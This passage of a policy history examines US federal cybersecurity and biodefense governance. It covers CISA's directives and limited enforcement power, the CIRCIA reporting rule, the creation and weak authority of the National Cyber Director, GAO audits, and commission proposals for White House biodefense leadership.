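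The change was mostly one of standing, since CISA began with little more legal power than the directorate had. The new standing still had some value. Sponsors hoped that a recognizable agency would win more trust from companies and states, and CISA is harder for a president to dismantle because it was created by law.

CISA had ordinary regulatory power over private firms through one program, which inspected the security of high-risk chemical plants under rules that predated the agency. Congress let the program expire in July 2023.

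CISA's budget still grew, mostly through later appropriations, from about $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2019 to about $2.9 billion in 2024. Congress added another $650 million in 2021, after the SolarWinds breach. By the end of 2024 the agency had about 3,400 employees. CISA paid more than $138 million in retention incentives from 2020 to 2024, and the DHS inspector general found that it had kept no proper record of who received them, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*.

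CISA was still a small part of the government's cyber workforce. For GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025), 23 civilian agencies reported at least 63,934 federal employees in cyber and related technical jobs as of April 2024, along with 4,151 contractors. GAO called the figures incomplete and unreliable, and they include many people who do general computer work, but by this count CISA had perhaps one in twenty of the federal employees. The agencies still employed the people who had to repair their networks, so CISA's influence depended on getting other departments' staff to act.

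### A Binding Operational Directive, step by step

CISA's strongest tool for this is the binding directive, which it issues on the secretary's behalf. Directive 22-01, dated November 3, 2021, is an example.

Agencies had too many software flaws to fix them all at once. Companies and researchers reported 18,358 new ones in 2020 and rated 10,342 of them, an average of 28 a day, critical or high, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). Staff have to test each repair, because an update can break other programs. Yet attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws. A severity score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and attackers often combine several less serious ones. CISA therefore decided to publish a list of flaws attackers were known to be using and require agencies to deal with those first.

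According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw goes on the list if it has a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker. The evidence comes from security companies, researchers, foreign governments and CISA's own work with victims. CISA aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

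Once a flaw was listed, every civilian agency in the executive branch had to fix it by a deadline, including in systems that contractors ran for them. The deadline was two weeks for flaws with a register number from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, though CISA could shorten either in case of grave risk. National security systems and certain military and intelligence systems were exempt. Each agency also had 60 days from the start of the directive to rewrite its procedures and assign responsibilities.

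CISA gives no waivers. An agency that cannot install the update in time must take the equipment off its network or isolate it. This is hard to do when an old, unsupported machine runs an essential service, and CISA asks agencies to raise such cases early so that they can work out the options together.

CISA checks compliance mainly through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which gives agencies monitoring tools and a shared dashboard that automatically flags listed flaws. From October 2022, agencies that had not moved to the dashboard had to file updates every two weeks through another system. Commercial cloud companies report to the agencies they serve, which then report to CISA. CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet, but these scans miss flaws visible only from inside the network.

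CISA relies heavily on data from the agencies it is checking. Officials at four agencies told GAO that the monitoring program helped automate their security reporting, while officials at seven others said they had to correct errors in the data by hand. Each year CISA reports the results to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director, a White House adviser whose post Congress created in 2021.

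CISA said in 2023 that agencies were fixing listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. These figures are encouraging, but they compare two kinds of flaw, not the same agencies before and after the directive. The comparison also favors the list, because CISA lists only flaws that have a clear remedy.

Attackers also move faster than a two-week deadline. By CISA's count, 42 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited were in use on the day they became public, and half within two days. The deadline could not stop the first wave of attacks, but it could shorten the time that agencies stayed exposed to later ones.

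In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the 2021 directive and one from 2019 with a single order, BOD 26-04, under which agencies fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. Some low-risk repairs can wait for the next major upgrade, according to ExecutiveGov. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI, which has increased the number of flaws found and shortened the time defenders have to fix them.

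### Binding in law, but hard to enforce

Agencies are legally required to obey these directives, but CISA cannot punish one that does not. A September 2026 audit by the DHS inspector general of a December 2024 directive shows how much this can matter. The directive covered security settings for cloud services such as e-mail and document storage, and required more than a password at login.

Forty of 102 civilian agencies missed the first deadline, in February 2025, to give CISA a full inventory of their cloud accounts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026). By late April, 53 had not installed the required assessment tools, and in June, 88 missed the deadline for adopting the required settings. In February 2026, 76 percent still had not complied, according to SC Media's *Federal agencies fail to meet cloud security directive deadline*.

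These figures probably overstate the problem, since an agency counted as a failure unless it had adopted every mandatory setting. The audit also covers a period in which CISA was losing staff. But ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the failures, since CISA held more than 80 outreach sessions, helped 17 agencies directly, warned those that had fallen behind and reported each missed deadline to OMB. The inspector general concluded, as Starks (2026) also reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, that CISA lacks the power under current law to compel agencies to comply. He therefore made no recommendations to CISA.

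OMB can put some pressure on an agency through its technology budget. CISA can set the standard and measure how far agencies fall short, but any penalty has to come from the White House. The patching directive probably fared better because its tasks were narrower. An agency can install one update in two weeks more easily than it can change how all its employees log in.

### Companies and the agencies that already regulated them

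Outside the federal government, CISA's directives are advice. When CISA (2021) announced the list of exploited flaws, it "strongly" recommended that businesses and state and local governments use it too. The directives reach companies indirectly, mainly through federal contracts. FedRAMP (2022), the program that approves cloud services for government use, passed on the directive's requirements to cloud providers that serve agencies. Those requirements did not apply to a power company or hospital that sold nothing to the government.

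The regulators with real power over companies were in other agencies. The effect was visible in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast. The company contacted the FBI and paid a ransom of more than $4 million. CISA's acting director told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency and that the FBI had brought it in. Later that month the Transportation Security Administration, the part of DHS that regulates pipeline security, ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA, which did not have the power to issue that order itself.

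The arrangement left each industry with officials who knew it, and companies may speak more freely to CISA because it cannot fine them. The disadvantage is that CISA has to earn their cooperation by being useful.

In 2021, people in most critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that they had problems working with CISA, according to Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports*. CISA did not always answer requests in time, it shared information unevenly, and some people did not understand its organization or know whom to contact. CISA was then little more than two years old and had finished fewer than half of the tasks in the last phase of its reorganization, so the reorganization itself caused some of these problems. GAO collected complaints but did not measure how often requests went unanswered. Still, Monaco had described the same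 uncertainty about whom to call in 2016, and even with a single agency, some of these companies were unsure whom to contact within it.

### The slow move to mandatory reporting

CISA had limited visibility into private networks because companies could keep attacks secret. Concern about this gap after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks led to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) adds that fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine made the matter more urgent.

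Under CIRCIA, companies must tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department enforce it in court. This is the clearest new power over private firms that Congress has given the agency, but it covers only reporting, and CISA still could not require a pipeline company to secure its network.

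Congress left CISA to decide the details, including which companies have to report. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most small businesses would be exempt. Industry objected to the number of organizations covered, the cost and the overlap with other federal reporting rules.

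The overlap results from the divided responsibility that CISA was supposed to reduce. A hospital that loses patient records to a ransomware gang already has to report the breach to the Department of Health and Human Services under medical privacy rules. CIRCIA would add a report to CISA with a different deadline and purpose. A proposed exception would cover only companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

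CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. A DHS shutdown in the spring of 2026 delayed meetings with industry until June, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the National Law Review expected it to take effect in early 2027. Meanwhile, CISA has improved its voluntary reporting form. More than four years after Congress passed the law, no company has had to send CISA a report under it.

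## 2018 to 2024: a National Cyber Director created by law

In May 2018, six months before CISA was created, the Trump administration abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator. Obama had established it in December 2009 and appointed Howard Schmidt, a former colleague of Richard Clarke. The coordinator worked on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, and, like Clarke, had no powers granted by law. The job was to align the agencies' cyber policies and draw up a national strategy. By 2018 it also included managing how the Pentagon carried out its cyber operations, according to CyberScoop.

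Rob Joyce, Donald Trump's first cybersecurity coordinator, left on May 11, 2018, after 14 months and returned to the NSA. The following Tuesday, NSC staff learned by e-mail that the post had been eliminated to "streamline authority" for the senior directors who led most of the council's teams, UPI (2018) reported. John Bolton, the new national security adviser, wrote that officials had already made cybersecurity a "core function" of the national security team. An NSC spokesman promised less bureaucracy and more accountability, according to CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated*. He also said the council's two senior directors for cyber policy sat near each other and could coordinate in real time, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*.

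The coordinator had also worked to get the departments to agree, which is probably harder than getting two officials in neighboring offices to agree. After Joyce left, nobody in the White House had this as a main job. When Trump issued a cyber strategy in September 2018, he left coordination to the NSC staff as a group. GAO objected in 2019 that the strategy put no official in overall charge, and said this mattered more now that the coordinator was gone. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) recounts that in September 2020 the agency advised Congress to consider creating a White House leader by law, with authority over matters such as budgets. A commission had drafted a proposal for such a position by then.

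### The Solarium Commission's proposal

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, an annual law that sets defense policy and often includes other measures. The commission's 14 members were four members of Congress, four executive branch officials and six outside experts. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, led it. The staff conducted more than 400 interviews, and the commission published a report with 82 recommendations in March 2020.

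An expert panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had proposed a White House cyber office in December 2008, and another commission asked for clearer White House leadership in December 2016. This time, four of the people making the proposal were members of Congress, who could introduce it as a bill and vote for it.

Two of those lawmakers, with a fellow commissioner, explained the choice to a House committee in July 2020. According to Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020), in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*, the commission had weighed four arrangements:

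- a new cabinet department for cybersecurity
- a separate cyber agency whose director would report to an existing department
- a senior cyber adviser inside the NSC, with the standing of the homeland security adviser
- a new office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House offices that advise the president and coordinate the departments

The commissioners conceded that a new department or agency would carry more weight, but they rejected both because building one would take years and could delay or even prevent improvements that were needed soon. The slow start of DHS's cyber unit after 2003 gave them reason to worry about this. They preferred to strengthen CISA and the agencies responsible for each industry.

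They argued against a stronger NSC post because White House cyber leadership had always depended on presidential policy. Its influence varied with each administration, and some presidents had left the job empty. An office created by law would outlast a change of president. Senate confirmation would give its head bipartisan backing and give Congress someone to question.

Andrew Grotto, a former NSC cyber official, warned that a president might confide less in a Senate-confirmed adviser, because congressional committees consider themselves entitled to testimony from confirmed officials. The commission's defenders replied that presidents discuss secrets with the secretary of defense, who is also confirmed. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, argues that the executive branch would treat the director as a pure adviser and resist congressional inquiries much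 as it does for the NSC. If he is right, the president can still confide in the director, but Congress gets less oversight than the commissioners promised.

### What Congress accepted and what it left out

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, after both chambers overrode Trump's veto. His objections to the bill were unrelated to the cyber director. Congress weakened the proposal, mainly by reducing the director's power over budgets.

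The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) proposed a National Cyber Director who could stop OMB, the White House budget office, from significantly changing an agency's cyber budget. By July the commissioners were asking for a milder power, modeled partly on the White House drug policy office, and the law was milder still.

| | Commission's report, March 2020 | Commissioners' testimony, July 2020 | Law, January 2021 |
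|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' yearly requests | Go to the director before OMB. Agencies must make the director's revisions or explain what prevents them | Director certifies to the agency and OMB whether a request fits the national strategy | Director reviews requests and advises agency heads whether they fit |
| Later changes | OMB needs the director's agreement for significant changes | Director reviews agencies' requests to shift money that would change cyber funding by more than 5 percent | No role |
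| Staff | About 50 | 75 to 100 | No total, but up to 75 hired outside normal civil service rules |

The commission had also wanted Congress to create one committee in each chamber to take over cybersecurity, as it had done for intelligence in the 1970s, but Congress did not. When GAO audited the new office's work in 2024, it addressed the results to the leaders of nine committees and subcommittees.

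### The director's powers, one by one

The law makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, but the president does not have to follow the advice or ask for it. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the director serves "at the pleasure of the President", and DeBacker notes that the executive branch has long denied that Congress can make a president consult a particular official. He adds that the law does not require the president to nominate anyone when the post is vacant. Because a law created the office, a president cannot abolish it with an e-mail, as the NSC did with the coordinator's post, but can leave it without a confirmed head.

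On strategy, the director leads the coordination of the government's cyber work by assessing how well the agencies are carrying out the national strategy and recommending changes to their organization, staff, spending and policies, which the agencies may decline. Subsection (f) leaves the authority of every department and agency head unchanged and bars the director from interfering in criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work.

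The president has to approve the response plans for major cyberattacks, and DeBacker found no power for the director to make an agency follow them. This is the case even though the duty to prepare for these attacks sounds stronger, because it makes the director responsible for "ensuring" that agencies carry out the plans.

The director reviews agencies' budget requests but cannot veto them. If the director tells an agency head that a request does not fit the strategy, the agency can still send it to OMB unchanged. The director's best hope is then to persuade OMB, which has power over agencies' requests.

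Reporting is the director's only duty with an audience outside the executive branch. Every year the director must report to the president, the national security adviser and Congress on the state of the country's cybersecurity, the strategy's effectiveness and the agencies' progress. An unfavorable report could embarrass a department into acting. But a director who works for the president is unlikely to publish harsh criticism of the president's own cabinet, and the law gives the director no power to demand information from an unwilling agency.

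The director may also issue regulations, which few White House offices can do, but only to carry out duties the law already assigns. In DeBacker's reading, hiring staff is the director's only power independent of the president.

Senate confirmation has one legal advantage, which is that a president can formally delegate presidential powers to a confirmed official but not to an ordinary White House aide such as the old coordinator. DeBacker suggested, for example, that Joe Biden could delegate his emergency economic powers to the director to make companies report foreign cyberattacks. A president could therefore make the office much stronger without a new law.

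### Duties with few powers behind them

John Costello and Mark Montgomery helped design the office while working on the commission's staff, Montgomery as executive director. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, Costello and Montgomery (2021) argue that legislation alone does not give the director the powers to be effective. They write that the director had been given responsibilities but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president".

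Costello and Montgomery also defended this as intentional. Congress usually leaves presidents free to use their advisers as they like. The most powerful people in the White House, the chief of staff and the national security adviser, get their influence from custom and closeness to the president, not from statute. Costello and Montgomery expected Biden to fill in the director's role with executive orders. They thought a director with the president's confidence could help CISA in particular, since it struggles to persuade departments to act against their own interests.

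That defense is reasonable for advice and strategy but weaker for budgets. In July 2020 the commissioners told the House, in testimony Montgomery helped prepare, that the power to coordinate policy would have "limited effectiveness" in changing what agencies spend and do, so they wanted the director to certify budgets. Congress then enacted a weaker power than they had asked for. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) describes the mismatch between the office's mission and its authority as a possible flaw in the original design.

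Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who had been a scholar-in-residence at the NSA and Cyber Command, objected to the new post and asked why a new law was necessary. Rovner (2021), in *A Lower Bar for the Cyber Czar*, compared it with the Director of National Intelligence, which Congress created in 2004 to pull the spy agencies together. That director also had a huge task and vague powers, and the largest agencies belonged to the Defense Department, whose secretary kept his authority over them. Rovner saw little evidence that intelligence had improved as a result. Whatever influence the director had came from the president's backing, which a president could have given to the official who did the job before.

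The abolition of the coordinator's post is a fair argument for creating the office by law. Informal influence disappears when the president or an adviser loses interest, while a statutory office keeps its staff and its duty to report, so a later president has something to build on. But the office's survival gives no reason to expect that the director will be influential at any particular time.

Rovner also objected that central direction suits clear, stable problems, and cyber threats are neither. He wanted agencies with special skills to be free to respond in their own way. That approach fits the work of intelligence officers and investigators better than it fits routine security. Civilian agencies had always had plenty of freedom in running their own computers, and many were slow to fix known flaws. Nobody seemed able to make them fix the flaws, and the new director could not either.

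### Building the office

Three months after the law passed, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman were still asking OMB for a list of "roles and responsibilities for federal cybersecurity" (The Washington Times, 2021). In June 2021, the Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, who had been deputy director of the NSA and a member of the Solarium Commission.

Congress had created the office without funding it, so Inglis began with $250,000 from a White House contingency fund. The infrastructure law of November 2021 provided the first proper funding, $21 million. In December Congress amended the statute to let the director borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years without reimbursing those agencies. This helped the new office find experts quickly but left part of its staff on other agencies' payrolls.

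The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022) named Kemba Walden as the first principal deputy in May 2022, along with two other deputies. Inglis said he was still building the office, 16 months after the law created it. An existing deputy, Chris DeRusha, was also the federal chief information security officer, who works on the security of agencies' computers at OMB, so the office had a working link to the people there who controlled the money.

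Inglis resigned in February 2023. The office had an acting director until December, when the Senate confirmed Harry Coker, a former executive director of the NSA. The office had a confirmed head for about 20 of its first 36 months. The law kept it in existence through the gaps, but an acting director is less able to get the attention of cabinet secretaries.

The National Cyber Director also had a rival inside the White House. When Biden took office, he created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology and gave it to Anne Neuberger, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work. She needed no Senate confirmation and started months before Inglis. The Solarium Commission had wanted the director to run the Cyber Response Group, the White House committee that manages major incidents, as the old coordinator had. With Neuberger's post in place, Costello and Montgomery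 thought it far more likely that the two would share leadership of the group. They also expected the deputy adviser to lead the writing of the national cyber strategy, while the director advised on it and then made sure agencies carried out the strategy.

In the end, Inglis's office did most of the work on the strategy. But when Biden issued it, he assigned the office to coordinate its implementation "under the oversight of" NSC staff. A Senate-confirmed director with duties set out in law thus worked under the staff of an adviser who had neither Senate confirmation nor a list of legal duties. This fit Costello and Montgomery's view of where White House power comes from, but it cannot have been what the commission wanted.

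### The 2023 strategy

Biden published the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which grouped 27 objectives into five pillars, in March 2023. The most important change was its approach to regulation. Presidents since Clinton had relied mainly on companies to act voluntarily, which, according to the strategy, had produced uneven results. The strategy called for minimum security requirements in critical infrastructure and for laws that would make software companies liable for selling insecure products.

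The director could not carry out either. Liability required an act of Congress, and Congress did not pass one. For infrastructure, the office asked regulators and the agencies responsible for each sector to study the risks, identify what they could require under their existing powers, and propose ways to fill the gaps.

The implementation plan followed in July 2023, and it shows how a coordinator without powers tries to get things done. The office and the agencies broke the 27 objectives down into 69 initiatives. Each one had:

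- a responsible agency, which had to lead the work
- other agencies that would contribute, where necessary
- a description of what the agency had to produce
- a completion date, given by quarter

CISA, for example, had to lead a rewrite of the national plan for responding to cyber incidents, and the State Department had to publish an international cyber strategy. The National Cyber Director's office met every month with the officials in charge of each initiative to check progress. If agencies disagreed, the office could raise the matter with assistant secretaries and then deputy secretaries. It also published the implementation plan, so outsiders could see which agency had missed a deadline. Its staff told GAO that agencies had completed 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023.

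Completing ten out of eleven is a good start, and it shows that the office could keep many agencies to a timetable they had agreed to, which the White House had rarely managed before. But agencies helped write the plan and had good reason to accept tasks they already meant to do, and the early deadlines probably fell on the easier items. The completion rate doesn't show whether the office could get an agency to act when it refused.

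The office worked through OMB to shape agency budgets. In June 2023 the two issued a joint memorandum listing the cyber priorities agencies should reflect in their fiscal 2025 budget requests, and they planned to issue one every year. This was probably the office's most useful means of influence, because agencies have to take OMB's guidance seriously. But it depended on OMB's cooperation, which a less friendly budget director could withdraw.

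### Too many rules

Companies had complained for years that several regulators asked them for similar security measures in different forms. A bank that also runs a payment network and sells services to the government may have to prove three times that the same safeguard is in place. The statute requires the director to work with the attorney general, OMB and other officials to coordinate the "streamlining" of federal cyber policies and, where appropriate, regulations.

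In August 2023 the office asked the public for examples of conflicting rules. It published a summary of the responses in June 2024, in which companies and trade groups said that overlapping rules raised their costs and took staff away from security work. These respondents stood to gain from fewer rules, but they came from many industries and made similar complaints.

The office could collect the complaints but had no power to change the rules. Regulators had written the rules under their own laws, and some were independent commissions that did not take instructions from the White House. In July 2024, Peters and Senator James Lankford introduced a bill to have the director lead a committee of regulators that would draw up common requirements. It had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025. CISA was also preparing to make incident reports mandatory, which could add another form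 to those already required.

In August 2025 Montgomery and Annie Fixler, his colleague at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, admitted that the office he had helped to create "has not performed up to expectations". They thought it had failed most in making federal cyber policy coherent, according to Mitchell (2025), in *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge*. The admission carries some weight because both had campaigned for the office. Montgomery and Fixler (2025) still saw it as the only body with the remit to prepare the government for a major attack.

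### GAO asks for results and costs

In February 2024, GAO published an audit that compared the 2023 strategy and its plan with six features GAO thinks any national strategy should have. It found four fully present: a clear purpose, an account of the problem and its risks, a division of roles among agencies, and an explanation of how the strategy fitted with other plans. GAO's draft had also criticized the office on how the agencies would work together and settle disputes, but GAO dropped that criticism after the office described its meetings and procedures.

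The plan only partly included the other two features. It listed tasks and dates but had no measures of whether networks became safer as a result, and no estimates of what the initiatives would cost. GAO had found much the same gaps in federal cyber strategies in 2013, under Obama, and in 2020, under Trump, so the new office had improved the organization of the work more than the evidence on its results.

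The office replied that outcome measures were not realistic yet because nobody in the field had good ones and how to develop them was still an open research problem. In the meantime, it would track the share of initiatives that agencies finished on time. GAO countered that officials could survey the people who receive government threat warnings to see whether their networks had become more secure, count the operations against criminal networks, and time how quickly agencies organized them. The Treasury Department was already collecting data on the number and value of ransomware incidents, with a total value of about $886 million for 2021. The office answered that GAO's examples measured output, or how much the government does, rather than outcomes.

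The office was right about operations against criminals, since the government could carry out more of them without reducing crime. It was wrong about ransomware losses, which are an outcome the public cares about. They are hard to use as a measure, though, because the total also changes when banks report more cases or a gang breaks up. Several years of figures, read alongside other evidence, would still be more informative than a list of finished tasks.

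On costs, the office said OMB's rules stopped it from publishing future budget plans, and that agencies paid for much of the work out of their ordinary budgets, where its cost was hard to separate. GAO accepted that some initiatives did not need a cost estimate but thought others clearly did, such as one to expand the Justice Department's teams for disrupting cybercriminals and hire more lawyers for them. Without an estimate, neither the department nor Congress could tell whether the initiative had enough money.

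Both recommendations were still open in August 2025, when GAO last recorded their status. The office had described its approach to outcome measures in February, and by August it expected to finish them with a 2026 update of the plan. It had nothing new to report on costs. GAO marks both recommendations as priorities, and its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) listed three for the office in all.

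## 2014 to 2024: biodefense commissions and a pandemic office

Biodefense had no equivalent of the National Cyber Director until the end of 2022, although GAO had been asking for permanent leadership since March 2011. The gap became obvious in 2014, when Ebola spread through West Africa and a man who had caught it in Liberia died in a Dallas hospital, where two of his nurses also caught it. Obama had closed the White House biodefense office he inherited from Bush, and he had no senior aide whose main job was dangerous outbreaks. That October he named Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, as his Ebola coordinator. Klain left after about four months, and Obama did not replace him.

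### The 2015 Blueprint

Also in 2014, a group of former officials set up the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which was renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2019. Neither Congress nor the president had asked for it. Its chairmen were former senator Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Universities, foundations and companies paid for the work. One of the other four members, James Greenwood, ran the biotechnology industry's main trade association, whose member companies would gain from some of the panel's advice, such as steadier funding for vaccines and drugs. That is a reason to be cautious about the panel's spending proposals, but companies had no obvious stake in who led biodefense at the White House.

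*A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), by the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, traced the country's vulnerability mainly to the lack of a leader at the top of government. As many as a dozen departments and agencies worked on biodefense. More than fifty political appointees held some part of the job, and most acted independently, with little idea of what the others were doing. There was no comprehensive strategy. There was also no single budget, so the panel assumed the government was spending too much in some areas and too little in others.

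Lieberman told a Senate committee that "no one is driving this bus," according to *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The panel's experts estimated federal biodefense spending at about $6 billion a year, but the government had no total of its own.

The panel opened its report with an imaginary congressional hearing. In the scenario, terrorists release a modified Nipah virus in Washington on July 4, 2016, and spread it among farm animals elsewhere, killing 6,053 Americans. Doctors and veterinarians who have never seen the disease take more than a week to recognize it. The scenario shows why the panel worried about divided responsibility, since the Agriculture Department would see the sick animals, HHS the sick people and the FBI the evidence of a crime. It is not evidence of how likely an attack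 is.

The panel made 33 recommendations, which it broke down into 87 action items, each with a deadline of one, three or five years. Besides a leader, a strategy and a unified budget, it wanted:

- an intelligence official in charge of biological threats
- the FBI to run the national laboratory that traces germs to their source
- part of the national medicine stockpile to be closer to the people who would need it
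- a replacement for the BioWatch air sensors
- the Environmental Protection Agency to be responsible for decontamination

Bush had already given the last of these jobs to the Environmental Protection Agency in his 2004 directive, with six departments in support. Eleven years later the panel thought someone still had to assign it, which suggests that naming a lead agency had not settled who was responsible.

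### Why the panel chose the vice president

The panel decided who should lead biodefense by reviewing what presidents had already tried. Some had relied on a department. In 1977 Jimmy Carter's health department was assigned to write a national strategy for pandemic influenza, but the White House finally wrote one itself in 2005. When H1N1 influenza arrived in 2009, Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, took charge because the Senate had not yet confirmed a health secretary. She had limited success in coordinating the other departments, and the White House took over. In 2006 Congress had created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response in HHS to lead across departments, but Obama passed over that office when he chose someone to run the Ebola response.

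White House staff had more influence, but their posts did not last. The NSC got its first dedicated biodefense official in 1998, on loan from HHS, but the post ended after the 2000 election. Ridge created a White House biodefense office in 2002, with one senior aide and three other professionals. Obama dissolved it when he merged the homeland security and national security staffs.

Writing such posts into law did not protect them either. In 2007 Congress created a Senate-confirmed coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, but Bush never appointed one. Obama filled the job twice without seeking Senate confirmation, and by 2015 it was vacant again. The panel concluded that Congress has difficulty telling a president how to organize the White House staff.

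Czars such as Klain had a high profile, but the panel thought they often lacked authority because each oversaw only one piece of policy. It chose the vice president instead, who has a direct line to the president, can act as the president's proxy, and holds an office that exists in every administration. The panel wanted the vice president to lead a council of deputy secretaries, with seats for a governor, a mayor, a tribal leader and company executives. The vice president would also review every agency's biodefense budget and, together with OMB, direct what agencies requested. Congress later gave the National Cyber Director much less authority than the panel had proposed for the vice president.

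The argument is convincing on access but weaker on authority, which the panel wanted to be sufficient "regardless of personalities or party in power". A vice president has almost no executive powers except those the president lends and can take back. The panel's example was Al Gore, who led Bill Clinton's effort to make government work better. Clinton and Gore both wanted that project to succeed, so it is little evidence of what a vice president could do when put in charge of a subject that interests neither the president nor the vice president.

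Vice presidents also have other priorities. In January 2016, eleven weeks after the panel published its report, Obama put Joe Biden in charge of a national effort against cancer, which had killed Biden's son the year before. Had Biden also led biodefense, it would have competed for his time with this personal cause. A busy vice president would probably hand the daily work to an aide, which would recreate the staff coordinator role that the panel had found inadequate and add a layer between the coordinator and the president. Vice presidents also spend much of an election year campaigning. A president can reassign the work of a vice president who neglects it but cannot dismiss the vice president.

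The panel's proposal to put the vice president in charge had some merit. No reorganization of the NSC could abolish the vice president's office, and the public would know whom to blame if biodefense were neglected. Congress would benefit less, because vice presidents do not normally testify before its committees. Neither Obama nor Donald Trump adopted the idea. Obama considered it but instead set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense on the NSC staff, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021).

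### The dispute over the NSC directorate

The new directorate lasted about two years. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the NSC staff in May 2018, the same month the White House abolished the cyber coordinator's post. John Bolton, the national security adviser, closed the directorate and spread its staff among other teams. Few people outside the field paid much attention until COVID-19 reached the United States.

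In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in the Washington Post that Trump had closed the pandemic office and that its absence had slowed the response. A few days later Tim Morrison, who had run the team that absorbed much of its work, replied in the same newspaper that the White House had merged the office, not dissolved it. He said it had combined three overlapping groups, which dealt with arms control, weapons of mass destruction and global health, as part of a reduction in an NSC staff that had grown too large under Obama. He argued that the merged team was stronger and kept the necessary experts.

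Each was defending an organization they had led, and each was partly right. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) records both that Trump eliminated the directorate and that the NSC staff kept responsibility for biodefense. Some of the expertise therefore remained, but no senior official now worked only on outbreaks, and Morrison's team also had to deal with nuclear weapons and arms treaties.

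It is much harder to say whether this affected the response to COVID-19. TIME reported that health experts have argued it contributed to the erratic federal response in early 2020. However, NSC staff were among the first in the White House to press for travel restrictions in January 2020, which suggests that the warning was getting through. A separate directorate might have pushed sooner for tests and masks, but it could not have made the president accept its advice.

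### A national strategy led by the health secretary

The panel had more success with its call for a single strategy. In December 2016 Congress ordered four departments to write one together, and on September 18, 2018, the White House issued the National Biodefense Strategy. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and listed more than 240 activities under five goals. Trump signed a memorandum that day assigning responsibility for carrying out the strategy.

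He put the secretary of health and human services in the chair of a Biodefense Steering Committee. The other members were the attorney general, the secretaries of state, defense, agriculture, homeland security and veterans affairs, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Staff from more than a dozen agencies formed a Biodefense Coordination Team, which sat in HHS. The national security adviser led on policy. In GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), the auditors describe the yearly process that was supposed to connect the strategy to spending:

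1. Each agency lists all its biodefense programs and what they cost.
2. The coordination team compares the lists with the strategy's goals and looks for gaps and duplication.
3. The agencies and the national security adviser agree on joint guidance about priorities.
4. Each agency follows the guidance when it writes its budget request to OMB.

Officials at all eight agencies on the committee told GAO the process was somewhat or very well designed. Some said it was the first time the government had tried to look at all its biodefense work together. If the process had worked, it would have supplied the budget that Lieberman complained was missing.

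The first year went badly, partly for ordinary reasons. Some agencies had no separate budget line for biodefense and had to estimate, for example, how much of a program for all kinds of disasters counted as biodefense. Others gave the work to people who already had full-time jobs. The computer system for entering the figures had glitches, and a government shutdown took up some of the time available.

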